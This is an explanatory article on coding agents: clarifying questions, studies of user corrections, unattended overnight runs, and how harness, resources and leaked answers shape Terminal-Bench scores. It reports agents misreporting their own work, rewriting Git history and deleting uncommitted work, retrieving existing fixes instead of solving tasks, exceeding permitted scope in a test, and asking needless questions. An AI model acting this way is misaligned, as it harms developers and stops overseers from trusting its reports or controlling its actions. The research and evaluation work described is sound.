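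Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software company Cosmic. An agent may therefore ask the most questions on the jobs that people would most like to leave running overnight.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. So a session with automatic approval may still depend on someone watching it.

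The study covers one company's products, and its Claude Code data come from interactive sessions, so they don't show how agents behave in headless runs. Claude assigned the labels, and the researchers couldn't check the sessions by hand because of privacy rules. They also didn't measure whether Claude stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong ones or ask unnecessary questions.

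A later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. In an unattended run, the agent also has to decide what to do wherever the request doesn't say.

### What users correct

Session logs published by developers provide a check on Anthropic's figures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted or pushed back on about half of turns, mostly by correcting the agent after it had finished.

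Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the 3% is much lower than Anthropic's rates. Cosmic's 16.4% covers only the hardest tasks, and the two studies had different users and labeled questions differently, so the gap could have several causes.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with another collection of public logs. In 20,574 sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misread the request in 27% and misreported its own work in 23%. An episode could count in more than one category.

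Better questions would prevent only some of these. The researchers traced 15% of episodes to an incomplete or ambiguous instruction and 36% to an agent not following a clear one. Questions matter most for misread requests, 44% of which involved a gap in the prompt. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and the agent built a page that scrolls forever. The causes are less certain than the rest of the data, because the model that assigned them agreed with human experts only 72% of the time and could not identify a cause in 27% of episodes.

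About 90% of the episodes only wasted effort and reduced trust, and another 8% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted work the developer had not yet committed. This is reassuring only for attended sessions, where developers could stop the agent before it went further.

Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible fix, 91% needed the developer to push back, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. The method exaggerates this difference because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer objected, which left out mistakes that the agent noticed and fixed first.

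### Experiments that take information away

Researchers can't tell from logs whether a question would have changed the result. They test this by taking a task that agents can solve, removing some of the information, and comparing agents that are allowed to ask for it with agents that aren't.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much asking questions helps when a bug report lacks detail. One model shortened each of the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified, and another, which had the full text, played the user. Asking raised the success rate by up to 74% over working from the short report alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the rate it achieved with the full report. But the researchers had to make questions compulsory, because the models hardly ever asked otherwise. When questions were optional, Qwen 3 Coder asked none, even when told they were critical to success.

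*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 285 tasks from three benchmarks, after removing one or two pieces of information from each task, such as the format of the result or the source of the data. Some agents had a tool for questioning a simulated user. These are the results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use connected software services. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

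| Model | Full task | Information removed | Removed, but the agent may ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The drop looks dramatic partly because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three of the models could already solve, and because agents had consistently failed half of the altered versions in trials. The gain of 21 to 32 points from asking is the more useful result.

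The pattern was less consistent in code repair. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and scored 79% either way, perhaps because it found much of what it needed in the code.

The wording of the prompt also changed how often the agents asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described a user waiting to answer. It asked 124 when the prompt described a busy executive and told it to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The 124 questions still led to about two thirds as much improvement in partial scores. An operator who will have to answer a queue of questions in the morning could use the same instruction to limit interruptions.

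In some tasks the user doesn't have the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge the customer twice. The owner doesn't know this, but an agent could find out by reading the logs.

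On 64 tasks of this sort, eight frontier models scored 53 to 67 points lower than they did with a full description, and making them plan first didn't close the gap. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions from SWE-chat and found that the first instruction left out something necessary in 56% of them. Users added useful requirements later, and 52% of these could have come from the project itself, so the rest probably needed a person.

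Current models ask few good questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model exceeded 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. Telling an agent to ask more could fill the queue with questions that the request already answers.

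### How long an answer stays useful

If an answer arrives late, the agent may already have committed to the wrong approach. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested this by supplying the missing information at fixed points in a run instead of letting the agents ask for it. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the desired result was unclear, and "input" means the agent didn't know which data or file to use.

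| When the information arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run, and that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Their MCP-Atlas results largely support this, but in their SWE-Bench Pro results, agents that got an answer even 90% of the way through a run did much better than those that never got one. A likely reason is that an agent can rewrite a patch once it learns what the patch should do. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations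 of task and model, so small differences mean little.

Asking early is still the safer choice. In 300 separate sessions where models could ask questions at any point, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked at the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### "Clean up old data," with nobody to ask

Suppose a developer types "clean up old data", starts an overnight run and goes home. The server's disk is 90% full. The agent finds three things the request might cover: 40 gigabytes of cache files the application can rebuild, 60 gigabytes of reports exported last year, and customer records more than two years old. "Old" could mean a month or a year, and "clean up" could mean delete, compress or move. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording like this can cause more trouble than a missing detail, because the model often guesses confidently when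 a missing detail might have led it to ask.

The best time to settle this was before the developer left. Anthropic's *best practices* recommends plan mode to avoid solving the wrong problem. Here, the agent would have found the three candidates after a few minutes of exploring, and the developer could have said which to remove. Exploring first also reduces the number of questions. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code before asking and got roughly as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which also puts all questions before the work begins, warns that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and clutter the model's context with irrelevant answers.

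But an agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed. At midnight it might discover that a monthly billing job reads the exported reports, a dependency the developer may have forgotten.

The agent could instead decide that "old" means more than a year, delete the matching exports and state that assumption in its final message. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled the gap without mentioning it. If the agent states its assumption, the developer can spot a wrong guess the next morning instead of when the billing job fails. Stating it doesn't restore the deleted reports, so this approach suits easily reversed choices, like a date format or the name of a new file.

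A more careful agent does only what it can reverse. It clears the caches, copies the reports to another disk and removes the originals only after checking the copies. Moving the reports to another folder on the same disk would be simpler but would free no space. For the customer records, the agent writes the deletion query and counts the rows it would remove, but doesn't run the query. Even so, the billing job will fail if it looks for the reports in the old place, and the application may run slowly while it rebuilds its caches.

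The agent could also leave the data alone, write the question to a file and work on something else, as Holloran's agents do. *AutoSwarm* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, shows that such a record needs the original request, who should answer, what remains unresolved and enough context to resume. Only the work that depends on the answer waits. If nobody answers within the time limit, the question stays open and the system doesn't treat silence as acceptance.

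A queued question has to make sense to someone who hasn't followed the run. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses the example of an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus", which should ask which Sarah, how much and why, instead of saying that it needs more information. For the server, a good question would be "May I delete the 60 GB of exported reports from last year? The billing job still reads them." A developer who finds thirty questions in the morning may answer them carelessly, and the disk keeps filling while the questions wait.

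While the question waits, the agent can look for the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent whose user is available only now and then. The agent can search its records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or submit a question, which it withdraws if a search succeeds. Let `r` be the chance that the answer is in the records at all, and `a` the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After `k` failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

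```
r·a·(1 − a)^k / (1 − r + r·(1 − a)^k)
```

If both chances are 50%, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17%, the third 10% and the fourth 6%. So it's worth looking for a data retention policy only once or twice. In the model, an agent with plenty of other work can also do better by asking sooner, because the person may answer while it works. Wang and colleagues assume that whatever a search finds is correct, but a real retention policy may be years out of date.

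If everything left to do depends on the answer, the agent should stop and report the three candidates, their sizes and the decision it needs. Stopping is the option least likely to destroy anything, but it can waste the night, and a full disk could take the application down. The agent can write a status such as "blocked" to a file that the outer loop checks, so that the loop doesn't treat the report as finished work or prompt the agent again.

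### Weighing delay against a wrong guess

Which of these is best depends on three quantities. Let `p` be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, `U` the cost of undoing the action, including any harm done before someone notices, and `D` the cost of waiting for an answer. A guess costs `p × U` on average and waiting costs `D`, so the agent should go ahead only if

```
p × U < D,   or equivalently   p < D / U
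```

Suppose that waiting until morning costs the equivalent of one hour of someone's work. With invented but plausible figures for the rest, the rule gives:

| Action | Chance it's wrong | Cost of undoing it | Average cost of guessing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the caches | 5% | 2 hours | 0.1 hours | go ahead |
| Move the reports to another disk | 30% | 1 hour | 0.3 hours | go ahead |
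| Delete the reports | 30% | 40 hours | 12 hours | wait |
| Delete the customer records | 30% | 2,000 hours | 600 hours | wait |

If the disk were going to fill up at 3 a.m. and take down the company's website, waiting might lose 20 hours instead of one. Deleting the reports would lose 12 hours, so it would then pass the test. But moving them frees the same space and loses only 0.3 hours, so the agent should choose the action that solves the problem with the smallest loss, not just any action that beats waiting. When the developer is still at the desk, waiting takes a few minutes and interrupts their work, so asking is the better choice far more often.

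Before leaving, the operator can lower `p` by answering questions in advance, `U` by making and testing a backup, and `D` by listing other tasks for the agent to do while it waits.

The calculation also helps rule out unnecessary questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores agents on whether they ask for the facts their decision depends on. A solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision. On the server, the agent would clear the caches whether they were a week old or a year old, so it has no reason to ask about their age.

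The rule is least reliable when a mistake would do the most harm. The agent would need to be at least 99.95% sure before deleting the customer records, because `D / U` is 1 in 2,000. None of these experiments suggests that models can judge their own uncertainty that precisely. The best model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested told complete bug reports from shortened ones 89% of the time. A fixed block on irreversible actions is therefore safer than relying on the agent's own estimate.

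An agent can be confident about what the user wants and still lack permission to do it. *Designing for Doubt* treats the lack of clear approval as a separate reason to stop when the next step would make a real commitment or a high-impact change. For example, the agent might correctly guess that the developer wants the old customer records deleted, but the developer may not have the authority to approve it.

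## How much of an autonomous benchmark score comes from the terminal and the time limit?

An agent in a benchmark can't ask anyone which design the user wanted or whether it may delete a file. The benchmark's developers settle such questions beforehand, and a script checks the agent's work afterward. The score is usually a percentage listed next to the model's name, but it depends on the harness, the machine and the time limit as well as the model.

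### A trial on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench launched in May 2025 with 80 tasks. Each had a Docker container (an isolated environment prepared for that task), a written instruction, a solution that a person had verified, and a set of tests. Since version 3.0, a trial has worked like this:

1. The framework starts the container and gives the agent the instruction and the time limit.
2. The agent works alone until it finishes or runs out of time. It may use the internet, but the instruction forbids looking for solutions to the task.
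3. The framework copies the results, such as a program, a database or a 3D model, into a second container.
4. The tests run there and decide whether the trial passed.

The second container keeps the tests out of the agent's reach. It also lets Terminal-Bench regrade old trials after someone repairs a faulty test.

One of the first tasks shows why the tests don't rely on the agent's account of its work. The agent had to fit two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of how a material scatters light. The file gave wavelengths, but the agent looked for the peaks at positions meant for a different unit. The resulting fit was nonsense and included negative amplitudes. The agent announced a sanity check but still didn't notice the problem.

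Version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks. The project's instructions now name version 4.1, but these leading scores from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* are for 4.0:

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 64.8% ± 3.1 | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 61.8% ± 2.9 | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 58.2% ± 2.8 | $3,300 |
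| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 58.2% ± 3.1 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 57.9% ± 3.8 | $6,200 |

On Artificial Analysis' separate *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, Kimi K3.1 Pro is first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, each worth 1.5 points, so the gap between first and third place is about two tasks.

Scores from different versions of a benchmark are hard to compare. Terminal-Bench numbers its releases by how a change affects old results. The first number goes up when the agents' tasks or environment have changed, which means every model has to run again, and the second goes up when only the tests have changed, so the old runs just need regrading.

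### Why approval prompts spoil the measurement

Merrill and Shaw built Terminus partly because agents that stop to ask for approval were not "the most appropriate scientific instruments" for comparing models. If nobody answers, the run can fail even though the model could have done the task. If a researcher answers, the score includes that researcher's judgment, and another researcher might have refused the same command. A list of permitted commands causes a similar problem because it can rule out a solution the model would have found.

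These products can now run without asking anyone, so that objection is much weaker than it was. Every entry in the table above uses a harness made by the model's own developer, so comparing Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra also means comparing Claude Code with Codex.

### One model, four scores

GPT-5.5 has at least four published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two come from the official leaderboard, and R&D World (2026) reports the others:

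| Who ran it | Harness | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own setup | 88.0% |
| Official leaderboard | Codex CLI | 83.4% |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | about 81% |
| Official leaderboard | Terminus 2 | 78.2% |

The spread of almost ten points is enough to reverse a comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 78.9% in OpenAI's chart, nine points behind GPT-5.5, but 82.7% in Anthropic's own tests with mini-SWE-agent, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. Each company's figures put its own model ahead. The difference between the two results could reflect different effort settings, time limits or machines as well as different harnesses.

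Running every system under the same conditions helps, but it doesn't isolate the cause of a difference in scores. Bin and colleagues made such comparisons for their survey and found that performance depended on the benchmark. They warn that these comparisons offer limited evidence about which component is responsible for a result.

Equal scores can also mislead. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is subtitled "How matched scores can hide command-path failures", which are failures where a command changes on its way to the program. One agent might lose several steps to these failures and recover, while another never encounters them, and a test of the final state would pass both.

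### Changing only the program's input

The Tripwire benchmark gives cleaner evidence about the terminal because Yang and colleagues kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the input. They ran eight models in mini-SWE-agent on the 15 tasks in which a program prompts for an answer. Each model had 45 runs with input closed and 45 at a terminal where nobody answered.

| Model | Successes, closed input | Rank | Successes, terminal | Rank |
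|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35 | 1 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 33 | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 32 | 3 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 | 4 | 29 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 29 | 5 | 31 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26 | 6 | 25 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25 | 7 | 32 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 9 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

Llama-3.3-70B moved from seventh place to third. To compare the two rankings as a whole, Yang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of models. Of the 28 pairs, 20 kept their order, 7 swapped, and 1 tied at the terminal, which leaves 27 untied pairs there. The correlation is

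```
(20 − 7) / √(28 × 27) ≈ 0.47
```

Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated ones would give about 0.

The ranks make the differences between models look larger than the scores do. With a terminal, second place and joint fifth are only 4 runs out of 45 apart. Since each task contributes three runs, a different result on two tasks could account for that gap. Llama-3.3-70B improved by more than that, from 25 successes with closed input to 32 with a terminal. Its false successes also fell from 14 to 4, so with closed input it had probably accepted many commands that returned 0 without doing anything.

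The effect should be much smaller on an ordinary benchmark, where few commands show an interactive prompt. On the versions of the 15 tasks that had no such prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded in all 45 runs under either condition. The choice of input could still change a close ranking, but it can't plausibly explain the ten-point spread in GPT-5.5's scores.

### Memory and processor limits

The machine running a benchmark can affect the score more than the input does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

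A container has one setting for how much memory the system reserves for it and another for how much it can use before the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended value, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a trial. The official leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended values to no cap.

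| Resource setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended values, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Up to three times the recommended values | 2.1% | no clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

The extra room, up to three times the recommended values, mostly prevented crashes in trials that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it made some tasks easier. Between the second and third rows, errors fell by 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the gain.

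For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some LLMs begin by installing many Python data science packages. With a tight memory limit, the container crashes during the installation, before the LLM has written any of its solution. Other LLMs write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favors the second approach, though both would work on a larger machine.

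SWE-bench was less sensitive. On 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction across its own models but varied in size. It hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies.

### Time and step limits

Anthropic notes that time limits also affect scores in some configurations, but it doesn't say by how much. A time limit could change which model scores higher. In an invented example, model A can solve 70 of 100 tasks but needs more than half an hour for 15 of them, while model B can solve 60, all within half an hour. B would win 60 to 55 with a 30-minute limit, but A would win 70 to 60 with an eight-hour limit.

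Delays unrelated to the model's ability also count against the time limit. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model service responded more slowly at busy times, though it didn't measure this formally. Time that a program spends waiting for input counts against the limit too.

The time limit probably has very little effect on the leading models' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Following Anthropic's method, the developers ran the tasks with generous resources and then chose settings that didn't affect the final results.

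Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception. It sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum reply length, and its full run used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The developers hadn't enabled a setting that allows longer replies, so the reply limit may partly explain its score of 12.4%.

The move from Terminal-Bench 3.0 to 4.0 shows how hard it is to separate these effects afterward. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same on version 3.0, with 34.4% and 33.8%. On version 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and Fable 5 scored 44.5%. Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, but that can't explain Fable 5's improvement, because the average number of tasks it solved also rose, from about 25 out of 74 to 29 out of 66. The increase must come from the repaired tasks, the larger allowances, different run settings or chance, and the published scores don't show how much each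 contributed.

Some benchmarks also limit the number of steps. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* raised its limit in mini-SWE-agent from 250 steps to 500 for newer models, to give them more room to explore. A newer model's lead over an older one on that leaderboard may therefore be partly due to the extra steps.

### Chance, leaked answers and broken tasks

An agent's benchmark score varies between runs even when the setup stays the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was chosen. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model favor its most likely output, didn't remove the variation. An improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise if each system was run only once.

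Access to the internet and to a project's history can affect a score more than any of the limits above. Cursor audited successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the later Git history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, which widened the gap between the two models from 12 points to 19. Some of the lost successes may have come from legitimate uses of the internet.

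Terminal-Bench's developers allow internet access because they want to test agents with all their usual tools. They report that telling agents not to look for solutions is "surprisingly effective", though they removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public.

Some benchmark tasks may be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Snorkel AI reports that some resource limits in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were too tight for a valid solution to finish. Evaluators also sometimes leave tasks out. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. The missing 23 problems are 4.6% of the benchmark, which is more than the score gap between many models ranked next to each other.

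### Task length, running time and repeated success

People often describe an agent's autonomy in hours, but the hours can measure different things. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon might need only 20 minutes for a four-hour task, and it would fail about half of such tasks.

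Running time is how long the agent itself works. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 took an average of 7 minutes and 43 seconds per task in Terminus 2. A longer run doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with a simulated running time of about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% with a simulated time of about 75 minutes. Running time also doesn't show how long a person would need for the same work. The eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0 doesn't mean that its tasks would take a person eight hours, and Nuro's seven-hour overnight run doesn't show that its agent could do seven hours of an engineer's work.

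Neither quantity shows how often an agent succeeds every time. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is

```
0.8^5 ≈ 0.33
```

But a benchmark score of 80% is an average, and the chance of success can vary from task to task. An agent that always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20 gets five out of five on those 80 tasks. An agent that fails each task exactly once in five attempts has the same 80% average but doesn't get five out of five on any task.

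The figure that matters depends on the work. If an operator assigns five different tasks, drawn at random from a large set like the benchmark's, even the first agent has about a 33% chance of completing all five, because any of them may be one it can't do. For a nightly job that repeats the same task, the first agent is far better, because once it has succeeded it will keep succeeding.

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* reports both measures for GPT-6 Sol on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts at each. In the Terminus 2 harness, the model passed 78.7% of all runs and passed 68.5% of the tasks all four times, far more than the 38% that independent runs would give. In the AHE harness, it passed almost the same share of runs, 78.1%, but only 60.7% of the tasks all four times. An operator could therefore rely on seven fewer tasks with AHE, a difference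 that hardly appears in the average score.

The two measures can also rank models differently. On the 100 harder tasks in the same work, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average in Terminus 2 was about six points higher than GPT-6 Sol's, but GPT-6 Sol had two more tasks that it passed in all four attempts. That difference is too small to put GPT-6 Sol ahead, but DeepSeek's lead disappears when the agent has to succeed every time.

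Some companies have begun to publish such figures. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts at AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports. Its average score per attempt was therefore between 62.5%, if it failed the remaining questions every time, and 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once.

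### What a test without people leaves out

A benchmark task has to contain everything the agent needs, because nobody can supply it later. Terminal-Bench's reviewers check that the instructions match the tests and look for missing details. Real requests are often less complete, as Liu and colleagues found in developers' sessions. A high score doesn't show how an agent would handle a vague request while running unattended overnight. The score can also understate what the agent would achieve with a person available, since the test gives no credit for asking good questions.

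Mistakes in a container have no real consequences, and the tests mainly check the requested result. An agent could pass after deleting something else important, such as a credentials file. Merrill and Shaw hoped that Terminus and Terminal-Bench would show when people could trust such agents outside a sandbox, but the pass rate alone can't show that.

OpenAI built a separate test of whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Their Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores, 37.3% and 58.2% respectively, don't show this difference. OpenAI designed the test and trained both models, so Astra's result doesn't rule out that it would exceed its scope elsewhere.

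Automatic tests also limit what kind of work a benchmark can include. A script can check whether a server responds or a proof is valid, but it can't easily judge whether a design will be pleasant to maintain or a report will persuade its readers. SWE Atlas includes some of this harder-to-judge work. It has models explain in writing how a codebase works, then grades the explanations against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. The best models satisfy the whole rubric on about 30% of these tasks. An explanation can still be useful or confusing for reasons that the rubric's writers didn't think of.

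### Settings a benchmark report should state

Yang and colleagues ask benchmark maintainers to fix and report the input connection before they rank models. Bin and colleagues want reports to describe the system and runtime conditions and to include traces that others can replay. Anthropic asks for both memory settings, since the recommended value alone doesn't determine when a container dies. Adding the other effects described above gives a fairly short list. The entries here are for an invented run:

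| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Terminal-Bench 4.0.0, all 66 tasks |
| Model | exact version, reasoning effort, maximum reply of 128,000 tokens |
| Harness | name and version, standard prompt, no approval requests |
| Command input | closed, with tmux available |
| Time limits | 120 seconds before a command moves to the background, 8 hours per trial |
| Step limit | none |
| Memory and processor | 8 GB reserved, kill threshold at 24 GB, 4 processor cores |
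| Outside information | open internet, no later Git history |
| Attempts | five per task, with the average and the share that passed all five |
| Failed trials | separate counts of wrong results, timeouts, refusals and crashes |
| Resources used | total cost, tokens and average running time |

The list should include cost because runs with equal scores can differ greatly in cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the GPT-6 Astra run cost more than five times as much.

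Until evaluators publish and match such settings, Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points. By that rule, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Fable 5.1 are too close to rank on the version 4.0 leaderboard, and Opus 5.5's lead over Sonnet 5.5 is right at the threshold.
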